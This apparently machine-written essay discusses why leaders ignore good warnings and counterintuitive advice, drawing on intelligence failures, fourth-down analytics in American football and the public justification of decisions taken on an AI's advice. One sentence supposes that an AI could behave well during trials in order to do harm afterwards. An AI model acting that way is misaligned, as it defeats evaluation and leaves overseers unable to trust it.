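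Deception succeeds most easily when it confirms what the target already believes. ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* describes Hamas publicly seeking a ceasefire while secretly preparing to overrun the Israeli army's Gaza Division. German deception reinforced Stalin's belief that Hitler would not attack him. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) credits Egypt and Syria with a successful deception in 1973, but adds that Israel had enough information to see through it. It is hard to tell how much deception contributed to these failures, since the leaders might have kept their beliefs without it.

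Fear of provoking the attack affects leaders whether or not they believe the warning. Sweijs and colleagues call this self-deterrence and find it in Germany, France, the Netherlands and, to some degree, the United States. The evidence is clearest for Norway and Romania, because both thought an invasion likely and still sent only non-military help. In most other cases this fear is hard to separate from disbelief, because a leader who does not want to mobilise has a reason to doubt that it is necessary.

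The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that some intelligence failures are unavoidable. He thinks the main problem is psychological, because leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that each proposed solution creates new problems. For example, he doubts that appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view helps much. Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973, and in September 2023 the army also formed "red teams" to question whether Hamas was deterred. According to ynet, the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view, and their next report was due in November.

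Betts's argument is persuasive about any single remedy, but it is hard to test as a whole. He doesn't claim that every warning fails, so a success doesn't count against his argument, yet each new failure seems to confirm it. The argument also doesn't explain why governments with much the same intelligence reached different conclusions in 2022. Sweijs and colleagues found that only Britain took active steps against groupthink, which at least suggests that institutions can make a difference.

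### When ignoring a good warning is reasonable

Leaders can dismiss a good warning without any bias if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one crisis in 50 ends in an attack. An intelligence service warns of 90% of the attacks, but it also raises a false alarm in 20% of the crises that end quietly. In 1,000 crises there are 20 attacks, and the service warns of 18 of them. It also raises 196 false alarms in the 980 quiet crises. The chance that a warning means an attack is therefore

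18 / (18 + 196) = 0.084, or about 8%.

The warning has raised the probability of attack from 2% to 8%, but peace is still far more likely. Suppose that mobilising does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 10 if the attack came. At 8%, it prevents about 0.8 units on average, so the leader should not mobilise. Mobilising becomes worthwhile once it would prevent about 12 times as much harm as it does. It probably meets that threshold for a state that might not survive a surprise attack. An 8% chance would seldom justify striking first, though, because a first strike starts the war that the leader hoped to avoid.

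More warnings help only if they are independent. In the example, a warning is 4.5 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet crisis (90% against 20%), so each independent warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 4.5. Two warnings raise the chance to 29%, and three raise it to 65%. If Stalin's 87 warnings had been independent, they would have made an attack almost certain. But many of the sources could have been repeating the same rumours, and if the Germans had planted a story with several of them, their agreement would have been very weak evidence of an attack.

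The false-alarm rate matters more than the number of attacks caught. Here is the chance of an attack after a single warning, if the service still catches 90% of attacks:

| False alarms in quiet crises | Chance of attack after a warning |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

If the service caught every attack but still raised false alarms in 20% of quiet crises, the chance that a warning was correct would rise only from 8.4% to 9.3%.

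### Forgotten false alarms

The four cases are poor evidence of how often leaders are wrong to ignore warnings, because historians chose them for having ended in disaster. In the example of 1,000 crises, a leader who ignored all 214 warnings would be right 196 times, and people would remember the other 18. Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings also go unnoticed, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. A leader who mobilises in time may persuade the enemy to call off the attack, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

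Some leaders did act on warnings. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway next, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his aircraft carriers to wait there, and they sank four Japanese carriers. In October 1994 the United States rushed forces to Kuwait after Iraqi divisions moved towards the border. The Iraqis withdrew, and nobody knows for certain whether they would have invaded. The eight governments that armed Ukraine also acted on the warning of a Russian invasion, but their help did not prevent it.

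Dahl tried to reduce the selection problem by also studying terrorist plots that the authorities had stopped. He found that the authorities usually succeeded because they had specific information, often a tip from an informant or a member of the public. This supports his view that precision matters. But the police risk much less by arresting a suspect than a government does by mobilising against a neighbour, so leaders may act on precise warnings mainly when acting carries little risk.

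No one has a complete list of warnings, including those not followed by an attack, so how often leaders wrongly ignore them is unknown. The cases still show how a correct warning can fail. Israel's military inquiries found errors in how officers handled the evidence they had at the time, so hindsight does not explain all of the apparent mistakes.

### What a superhuman adviser would change

A superhuman adviser would probably handle noisy and vague intelligence well. In 2023 it could have read the Jericho Wall plan alongside the sentries' reports, the drills and the informant's date, and told Israel's leaders that Hamas was likely to attack on a particular holiday. It would be harder to deceive than a human analyst and should raise fewer false alarms. If leaders consulted it directly, subordinates like Golikov could not alter its warnings, and a chief of staff would not have to wait for an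 officer to mention the enemy's plan.

An oracle would still depend on the information a government collects. Hanauer and Connell report that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies, which it considered a waste of effort, and had paused its coverage of Gaza at night and on weekends. Hamas also understood the sensors on the border fence well enough to disable them at once. Roni Numa, the retired general who examined how the army handled Jericho Wall, blames the army's reliance on technology for the intelligence failure, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). An oracle could recommend recruiting more informants, but officials would have to take that advice before the oracle could give a good warning.

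Leaders would also have to know how accurate the AI was. A false-alarm rate of 1% would make a warning worth acting on, but to be 95% sure that the rate was no higher, they would need to see about 300 crises end without an attack or a false alarm. Until then, they could reasonably treat the AI's warnings much as they treat those of their own analysts. Stalin doubted Britain's aims as well as its accuracy, and a long record of accuracy would not have removed his doubts about its aims.

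A fixed doctrine could cancel most of the improvement from a more accurate adviser. Suppose a leader is convinced that her enemy does not want war and puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50. A warning from the ordinary service then raises her estimate only to about 0.4%. A warning from an adviser that raises false alarms in just 1% of quiet crises raises it to 8%, the same estimate a leader without the doctrine would reach after a warning from the ordinary service. To do better, the adviser would have to change her view of the enemy before the crisis, which would itself mean giving her counterintuitive advice.

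Even a leader who fully believed a warning would still face the burden of acting and fear provoking the enemy. An adviser could help by finding precautions that cause little disruption and are hard for the enemy to see, such as moving aircraft and air defences to new positions. But if the only adequate response is a general mobilisation, she may reasonably hesitate at a probability of 65%.

Some false alarms would remain because enemies change their minds. Putin could have called off the invasion of Ukraine at any point before it began, so an adviser could honestly have given only a probability. ynet reports that Hamas came close to carrying out the Jericho Wall plan at least twice before the October 2023 attack, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. An adviser that detected both preparations would have been right to warn each time. Israel's leaders would then have ordered two alerts,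 seen no attack, and had more reason to doubt the third warning in October.

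## How fear of blame delays sound advice: professional sports

It is easier to tell how often experts wrongly reject good advice in professional sport than in warnings of attack. Everyone agrees that the aim is to win, the results are public, and statisticians can estimate from detailed records which choices win more often. Coaches and managers also stake their jobs on these choices. Their response to good advice therefore shows fairly clearly how long experts resist it, and suggests why.

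### The fourth-down choice

In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to move it ten yards towards the opponent's end of the field. If it succeeds, it gets four more. Carrying the ball over the opponent's goal line is a touchdown, worth about seven points.

A team that has not gained its ten yards after three downs has three options on the fourth. It can punt, kicking the ball far downfield to the other team. If it is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points. Or it can "go for it" with an ordinary play. If that works, the team keeps the ball, but if it fails, the opponent takes over at that spot.

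For decades coaches nearly always kicked on fourth down. The best-known analysis of whether they were right is *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005), which an economics journal published in 2006. David Romer used records of 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons of the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league. He studied only the first quarter of each game, because later the score and the clock affect what a team should do.

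Romer first estimated how much each position on the field is worth, measured as the number of points by which an average team in that position would go on to outscore an equal opponent. Each position leads to another, so the values depend on one another:

value of a position = average of (points scored before the next position ± value of the next position)

The sign is plus if the team still has the ball and minus if the opponent has it. Romer solved for 101 such values together. A team starting a new set of downs one yard from its own goal line is 1.6 points worse off than its opponent, and the two teams are about even when it starts at its own 15-yard line.

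He then used 2,560 kicks to estimate the value of kicking. Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to estimate its value from those attempts, so he used 4,733 third-down plays instead. As a check, he looked at 1,338 fourth-down attempts from all parts of the game, and they turned out about as well as he had predicted from the third-down plays.

The clearest mistake came two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal from there almost always scores three points, and a touchdown attempt has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven, so both are worth about three points on average. But if the touchdown attempt fails, the opponent has to start in a bad position, two yards from its own goal line. Romer estimated that trying for the touchdown raised the team's chance of winning by about three percentage points, and that it was the better choice if it succeeded at least 18%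 of the time. Teams in his sample kicked all nine times.

Across the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, but went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better. Romer estimated that better choices throughout the game would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

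Coaches could reasonably object that they knew about the weather and their own players, while Romer worked with averages. He replied that this could explain their choices only if they knew on a large majority of fourth downs that their chances were well below average. In Scientific American, the football analyst Aaron Schatz argued that defences would adapt if teams went for it more often. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) notes that the records rounded the distance a team needed, whereas a coach could see whether it was an inch or a yard. Correcting for this makes the estimated mistake smaller, but almost all researchers still agree that coaches were too cautious.

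Some recommendations are also close calls. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) describes a play on which going for it appeared to raise the chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points. When the model was refitted to resampled data, a field goal was the better choice in 44% of the refitted versions. A coach would lose little by ignoring such a recommendation, but would lose more by ignoring the one two yards from the goal line.

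### How long coaches took to change

Romer's paper was online by about 2002. In a 2006 article for ESPN, the journalist Michael Lewis used it as his main example of how football people resisted useful ideas. Scientific American reported that fourth-down attempts had stayed fairly steady between 2002 and 2006. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) found much the same excess of caution in data from 2002 to 2013.

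The change came later and was fairly quick. It is clearest on fourth downs with about a yard to go, where the case for going for it is strongest. The figures below come from Fox Sports and from ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020).

| Season | How often teams went for it with a yard to go |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 42% |
| 2017 | Less than half the time |
| 2020 (first weeks) | 69% |
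| 2024 | 71% |

With a week left in the 2025 season, NFL teams had gone for it on fourth down 837 times, more than in any previous full season, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, which counts somewhat more attempts, gives an average of 30.75 per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. Seasons are now one game longer, so the rise per game is about 73%.

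Coaches still do not follow the advice completely. *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021) found that halfway through the 2021 season, teams had gone for it in 55% of the cases where the league's model clearly favoured doing so, the highest share in six years.

Romer suggested that coaches' later behaviour would show why they were so cautious. If they disliked risk, they would not change, but if they had misjudged the odds, better data and more computing power would gradually correct them. The rise in attempts suggests that they had misjudged the odds. But coaches may also have changed because the penalty for failing became smaller.

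### Undervalued batters and overpriced draft picks

Baseball teams seem to have corrected a similar mistake faster. A batter can help his team by hitting the ball a long way, which slugging percentage measures, or just by not getting out, which on-base percentage measures. In *Moneyball* (2003), Lewis described how the Oakland Athletics won many games on a small budget by hiring players who were good at reaching base and whom other teams undervalued.

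Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested this claim in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (2006). They found that an extra point of on-base percentage added more to a team's wins than an extra point of slugging, yet teams had paid more for slugging. In 2004, the year after *Moneyball* came out, teams began to pay more for on-base percentage. A later study described by Baseball Prospectus found a similar change starting in 2003.

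Other researchers disagree. *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, by Holmes, Simmons and Berri, found no lasting change in what players signing new contracts earned for reaching base. *Moneyball Revisited* (Yashiki and Nakazono, 2021) compared reaching base with slugging after adjusting for how much each skill varies, rather than point for point. It found that slugging contributed more to winning both before and after the book *Moneyball*, and that salaries since 2003 have undervalued it. If that is right, teams made their pay less efficient by copying a famous success.

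NFL teams have mostly ignored advice about trading draft picks. Each year teams take turns choosing young players, with the worst team going first, and they often trade their places in the order. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2013) examined 407 such trades. Teams relied on a standard price list called "The Chart", which valued the first pick at three times the sixteenth. Massey and Thaler compared these prices with each player's surplus value, which is the worth of his performance minus his pay. Surplus value rose through most of the first round, and the last player chosen in that round was on average a better bargain than the first.

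They give several reasons for the high prices, including overconfidence in spotting talent and fear of regretting a missed star. Competition did not correct the mistake because teams that recognize an overpriced pick cannot bet against it, and successful teams seldom have the earliest picks to sell.

Teams also discounted future picks at the steep rate of 136% a year, which made next year's pick worth only 42% of the same pick today. Massey and Thaler describe this as a rule of thumb, but a manager who might be fired before next year's draft would also have a selfish reason to prefer a player now.

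In *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, Brill and Wyner (2024) confirm the surplus-value result with newer data and find that teams' behaviour has changed little. But they argue that the prices can make sense if teams care mainly about finding an elite player. Teams may therefore have been right to reject some of this advice.

### Why a better choice can cost a coach his job

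In an article quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*, Lewis called going for it on fourth down more often excellent strategy but "a risky career move". Romer's estimates help show how both can be true. Suppose a team needs one yard on fourth down and is between 35 and 40 yards from the opponent's goal line. If it punts, it wins 51% of the time. If it goes for it, it has a 64% chance of getting the yard. It then wins 57% of the time if it succeeds and 47% if it fails.

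Suppose also that owners never dismiss a coach after a win, but dismiss him after 4% of ordinary losses and 8% of losses that follow a failed attempt. These rates are invented. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 such games.

| Choice | Games | Wins | Losses | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punts | 1,000 | 510 | 490 | 19.6 |
| Goes for it and succeeds | 640 | 365 | 275 | 11.0 |
| Goes for it and fails | 360 | 169 | 191 | 15.3 |
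| Goes for it, total | 1,000 | 534 | 466 | 26.3 |

Going for it wins 24 more games but raises the coach's risk of dismissal by about a third. Much less extra blame would still deter him. If owners dismissed coaches after just 4.5% of the losses that follow a failed attempt, his risk would be the same either way. That rate is so low because going for it prevents only 24 losses, while the extra blame applies to all 191 losses that follow a failure.

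Romer considered a different explanation, that coaches hate to see their chances of winning fall during a game. He found that a fall would have to matter to them roughly three times as much as an equal rise, which he thought was a lot. If coaches fear for their jobs, a much smaller bias is enough to produce the same choice.

It is hard to find proof that owners dismiss coaches for failed fourth-down attempts, but commentators do blame them. The Baseline Scenario (2009) complained that after a failed attempt announcers call the decision bad even when it was good. In October 2026 Dan Campbell, the coach of the Detroit Lions, went for it on fourth down deep in his own half with the score level and less than five minutes left, and the play failed. The Lions won anyway, and the league's model had rated the choice a toss-up, but Sports Illustrated's *Dan Campbell's Puzzling Fourth-Down Calls Nearly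 Cost Lions in Win Over Packers* still criticised him for it.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein show that a manager may sensibly copy others even if nobody dislikes new ideas. In their model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which are which. Able managers tend to notice the same facts and so reach the same conclusion, while the others respond to random noise. An employer who sees a manager differ from the rest therefore suspects he lacks ability. To avoid this, a manager may copy an earlier decision even when his own information points the other way. If the decision then fails, the employer is more likely to blame bad luck because the other managers failed too.

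A leader who alone had an oracle would face this problem whenever its advice was counterintuitive, because able people without the oracle would all disagree with her. If every leader consulted the same oracle, following it would become the safe choice, even when it was wrong.

Romer points out that herding explains why coaches stick to a convention but not why the convention was to kick. He suspects that caution learned in other situations is part of the reason. Soccer goalkeepers show that a convention can also favour action. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers saved about a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre and about one in seven when they dived, yet they stayed in the centre only 6% of the time. The researchers suggest that a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still, because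 diving is the norm. If goalkeepers stayed put more often, though, kickers would aim for the centre more.

Research on regret partly supports this explanation. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986) described two men who were each robbed after picking up a hitchhiker. One almost never gave lifts, and the other often did. Of the people asked, 88% thought the first man would feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticise the second man more. So a cautious coach may avoid a gamble because he expects to regret it if it fails, while a coach who gambles every week, like Campbell, may regret a failure less but be criticised more for it.

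Managers in other fields also admit to protecting themselves. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about "defensive" decisions, in which a manager chooses an option that protects them from blame over the one they believe is best for the organisation. About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. The true share could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit this.

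### How jurors and patients judge doctors who use AI

Doctors can face lawsuits as well as criticism. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American malpractice law gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. A doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, so following an AI's unusual recommendation adds legal risk even when the recommendation is better.

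Jurors may be less conservative than this suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, people judged doctors more favourably if they accepted it. Doctors got no similar benefit from rejecting a non-standard recommendation and giving standard treatment.

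Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had mock jurors read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it. So overriding an AI's correct advice can become the riskier choice for the doctor once that advice is on record.

Patients may think less of doctors who consult a computer. In experiments by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues (2013), people rated doctors who used a computerised diagnostic aid as less capable than doctors who decided alone, but they did not rate doctors lower for consulting a human colleague. These experiments took place before most patients had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed.

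Opponents would probably blame a head of government for following an AI's plan if it failed, and for ignoring the AI if a leaked record showed that it had been right. If she rejected a plan, though, nobody would learn whether it would have worked, whereas everyone would see an adopted plan fail. The evidence about radiologists applies better to warnings than to plans, because a warning, like a diagnosis of a brain bleed, can eventually be checked against what happened.

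### What ended the resistance

Nearly every football team made the same mistake, so no team suffered for it compared with its rivals. Economists used to expect competition to remove such mistakes, because firms that made them would lose to firms that didn't. Football seemed an ideal case, since coaches earned about $3 million a year on average when Romer wrote, and more than 20% of them lost or left their jobs each year.

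Even a team that followed the advice would have struggled to prove from its results that the advice helped. By the formula used earlier to test an adviser's record, detecting a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to 52.1% would take about 4,400 games, or more than 270 seasons for one team.

Fox Sports instead dates the change to the 2017 season, when the Philadelphia Eagles won the championship after playing aggressively on fourth down. One title is very weak evidence that the strategy works, but it gave other coaches a respectable example to follow. A loss after a failed fourth-down attempt might have delayed the change.

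Owners and staff also mattered. John Henry, who made his money trading with statistical models, bought the Boston Red Sox baseball team in 2002 and soon hired the baseball statistician Bill James. In 2016 the Cleveland Browns football team hired Paul DePodesta, who had helped to run the Oakland Athletics. By mid-2021 the Browns had one of the league's largest analytics departments and had gone for it in 12 of the 13 cases where the league's model clearly favoured it. The Los Angeles Rams hired a specialist in game management before the 2024 season. They went for it on 21.6% of fourth downs that season and 32.5% the next, according to the team's *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs*. These specialists do the calculations in advance, so they can give the coach a recommendation he can use in seconds.

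Public models may have narrowed the gap in blame between kicking and going for it. *What was lost?* (Yam and Lopez, 2019) describes a *New York Times* program that published a live recommendation for each fourth down. A coach who kicks against such advice can now expect criticism too. In June 2026, *Sports Illustrated*'s "Bears' Ben Johnson Still Trails Dan Campbell in One Critical Fourth-Down Area" faulted the Chicago coach for not going for it often enough, and also for passing up field goals in a playoff defeat.

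NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low* reports that teams averaged 3.5 punts per game in 2025, the fewest ever, but attributes this partly to new kickoff rules that let teams start further up the field. Better kickers have also turned some punts into field goals. The rise in fourth-down attempts with a yard to go is better evidence that coaches accepted the advice, and most of that rise came before the new rules.

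### Whether a one-off contest would leave enough time

| Advice | First published | When teams mostly followed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it more often on fourth down | 1978 | 2018–2020 | About 40 years, or 16–18 from Romer's paper |
| Pay more for reaching base | 1954 | About 2004, though researchers dispute this | About 50 years, or one from *Moneyball* |
| Trade early draft picks for later ones | 2005 | Not by 2025 | At least 20 years |

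The 1978 date is for a paper by Virgil Carter, a former professional quarterback, and Robert Machol. The 1954 date is for a magazine article in which the baseball executive Branch Rickey argued for on-base percentage. Early versions of the advice were cruder and reached fewer people, so the shorter delays are probably fairer estimates. They still suggest that experts can take 15 to 20 years to adopt sound but unconventional advice, unless a famous success speeds them up.

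Football coaches also had many chances to learn. Romer's data imply that going for it was the better choice on about 1,500 fourth downs a season, or roughly 25,000 between 2002 and 2018. A government in a contest for decisive strategic advantage might make only a few dozen major decisions, each in different circumstances.

Superhuman advice could shorten the delay if it were much more useful than Romer's. A team whose chance of winning rose from 50% to 70% would need about 47 games, or three seasons, to prove that it had improved, and its rivals would then hurry to copy it. States could react just as quickly if an adviser brought its user a run of obvious successes on smaller matters. But if a rival's first obvious success gave it a decisive lead, the others would learn that the advice was good after they could no longer use it.

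## The need to give reasons in public

A football coach who trusts the model can go for it on fourth down at once and answer for the result later. A head of government often needs other people's agreement before she can act. Her cabinet may have to approve a plan, the legislature may have to fund it, and an ally may have to lend its airfields. A court can block the plan, and voters can remove the government that tried it. All of them will ask her for reasons. If an oracle has privately convinced her, perhaps through years of good advice, she may have no answer except that the oracle recommends the plan.

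The simple account of the gain left out the people whose consent the leader needs. In its example, she followed counterintuitive recommendations 10% of the time and gained 4.0 units of a possible 8. Suppose she comes to trust the oracle completely, but each of the four counterintuitive steps needs the consent of her cabinet, her legislature and an ally, and each of them agrees 60% of the time. If they decide independently, all three agree about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and her gain rises only to 4.5 units. If the same argument would persuade either all three or none, they all agree 60% of the time and she gains 6.0. The need for consent reduces the gain from checkable advice much less, because she can show the cabinet the same treaty clause that convinced her.

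### Why power needs public reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of why governments owe citizens reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he started from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live. If a government coerces them on grounds that only some could accept, the rest are subject to other people's beliefs. He argued that on the most basic political questions, officials should therefore rely on values that all reasonable citizens could accept, such as equal liberty, and on facts that are widely accepted or available to anyone. He called this public reason.

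David Estlund, another philosopher, imagines a Pope who really does know God's will. Atheists could still object to a law whose only justification was Catholic doctrine, because being right does not by itself give anyone authority over others. Citizens could object in a similar way to an oracle that really did know the best strategy, if they could not test it. The comparison isn't exact, since voters have chosen the leader who consults the oracle, and she, not the oracle, would give the orders.

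In 2018 the computer scientist Reuben Binns applied public reason to algorithms. He argued that a duty to explain an automated decision settles little by itself, because the person affected may reject the explanation. A bank might defend refusing a loan by citing the past success of its statistical methods, which the applicant might not trust. Explaining would become a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but always accepting the applicant's would let anyone block even a fair and accurate system. Binns proposes requiring the bank to justify the system by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept. If the bank can say only that a neural network produced the answer, he thinks we may decide that it has failed to justify itself.

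Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that power itself creates a similar duty. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He concludes that the powerful must be able to explain how they reach decisions, including the computational tools they use.

### Reliability as a public reason

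A leader could answer that the oracle's record is a reason anyone can assess. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Bayer put aspirin on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some 70 years before John Vane showed how it relieves pain. Psychiatrists still do not know exactly how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Regulators approve a drug because patients who took it in controlled trials did better than those who did not, and the manufacturer need not explain how it works.

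People can follow that argument without knowing chemistry. Similarly, a finance minister could publish five years of the oracle's forecasts beside her own officials' forecasts and let the public see which were closer. Governors already order evacuations because the National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm, and the Center's record is enough to justify the orders. On this view, requiring the oracle's reasoning would hold it to a stricter standard than we apply to drugs.

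Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, reply that efficiency and accuracy are not enough to make a public decision legitimate. People subject to an official's power should have access to the reasons for what the official does to them. Residents of the city that the oracle recommends giving up may accept that the oracle is right nine times out of ten and still ask why they should be the ones to live under occupation. The oracle's record gives them a reason to believe that the plan will work, but no reason to think it fair to them, and they cannot refuse it as a patient can refuse a pill.

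The medical comparison seems sound for decisions that officials make often and where everyone agrees on what counts as success. It is much weaker for a war plan, because nobody has tested the plan in a trial and people disagree about how many lives a city is worth. Unlike a drug, an AI could also have aims of its own, and so could behave well during its trials in order to do harm afterwards.

### What the law requires

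American courts can strike down a government agency's decision if the agency does not explain it adequately. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that people could easily detach, which might save few lives. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

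An agency that gave "the system recommends it" as its only reason would almost certainly fail this test. One that published good evidence of the system's accuracy might pass, because judges do not ask whether the agency made the best choice, and they defer most to its scientific predictions.

A 2026 court case involved officials who tried to pass responsibility to an AI. The National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026) recounts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether each project involved diversity, equity and inclusion, then copied its explanations into the spreadsheets used to choose which grants to cancel. ChatGPT flagged a project about Chinese American veterans but not one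 for veterans in West Texas.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected* quotes Judge McMahon comparing this argument to a comedian's catchphrase. She held that when a government adopts an AI's classifications, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She ordered the agency to restore the grants, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

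The judge ruled on grounds of free speech, equal protection and lack of legal authority, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if a person had written every explanation. She did not decide whether an AI's answer could satisfy the duty to give reasons in *State Farm*, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. But the case suggests that officials who adopt an AI's advice must defend it as their own. The AI's written explanations also became evidence against the government, which might make a cautious minister reluctant to keep records of an AI's advice.

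European law gives some individuals a right to an explanation. In a case summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The Court ruled that the credit-rating company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

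An oracle's user could often give an explanation of this kind. The commander could tell the public that the oracle would have advised holding the city if the railway could carry 400 tonnes a day. People could argue about that reason, but they could not confirm that the railway was decisive. *Beyond transparency* criticises both disclosing how a system works and saying what would have changed its answer, because each leaves citizens dependent on experts.

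The EU's AI Act adds a broader right. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used in hiring, lending and policing, can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article still takes effect on 2 August 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that legislators postponed the main rules for these systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply. The right therefore probably has little to apply to before December 2027, although a court could read the provisions differently.

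Little of this binds a leader who is deciding on war.

| Legal duty | Does it cover war and foreign policy? |
|---|---|
| American agencies must explain their decisions | Not commanders in the field in wartime, nor the president personally |
| European companies must explain automated credit decisions | No, because it concerns decisions about individuals |
| Users of high-risk AI must explain its role under the AI Act | No, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

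Two other duties do apply, but a short letter satisfies either one. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to tell Congress within 48 hours why this was necessary, and the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. A leader who gave up a city on an oracle's advice would probably break no law by keeping the reason to herself, so the constraint on her would be political.

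### How citizens judge officials who take AI advice

Researchers have mostly studied this with invented cases. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) asked representative samples of Americans to assess a court decision that had turned out badly. On average, people blamed the judge about equally whether the judge had agreed with an algorithm or overruled it, and advice from the algorithm affected blame no more than advice from other sources. But people who thought the judge was avoiding responsibility blamed the judge more for agreeing.

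An AI adviser may protect a leader from blame slightly less than a human adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed selfish advice. On a scale where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser, the average was 37.8 for human advice and 35.7 for AI advice. The gap is under a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would hardly matter in practice.

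Explaining the decision may not reduce the blame either. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that simple explanations did not change how much people blamed an AI system, its designers or its users. How much people blamed the users depended mainly on how harmful they thought the decision was. If the same is true of governments, voters would judge the leader by what happened to the city, however well she had explained the decision.

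Explanations seem more useful for gaining consent before a decision than for handling blame after it. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) described automated decisions on visas and welfare fraud to Dutch participants, and found that explaining the decisions raised trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about ways of making decisions in the European Union. Respondents tended to see decisions made by an AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results as highly when politicians decided with an AI's help as when politicians decided alone, but still thought the existing arrangement more democratic.

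People therefore seem fairly comfortable with a politician who consults a machine. But these participants had nothing at stake, and none of the studies asked them to accept a large, visible loss because of advice that seemed wrong. Following an oracle's counterintuitive advice would often mean accepting such a loss.

### Evidence the public could not see: Iraq

In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments asked their publics to support a war in Iraq based on evidence that few people could see. Before Congress authorised the war in October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a 92-page estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which members could read in a secure room. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. The full text included a dissent from State Department analysts, who doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its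 nuclear programme.

On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the case to the UN Security Council with satellite photographs and recorded conversations. His claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let the CIA question before the war. The defector later admitted he had made the story up.

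The United States and Britain failed to win the Council's approval and invaded anyway. Inspectors found no stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, and in 2016 a British inquiry concluded that ministers had presented the intelligence with more certainty than was justified.

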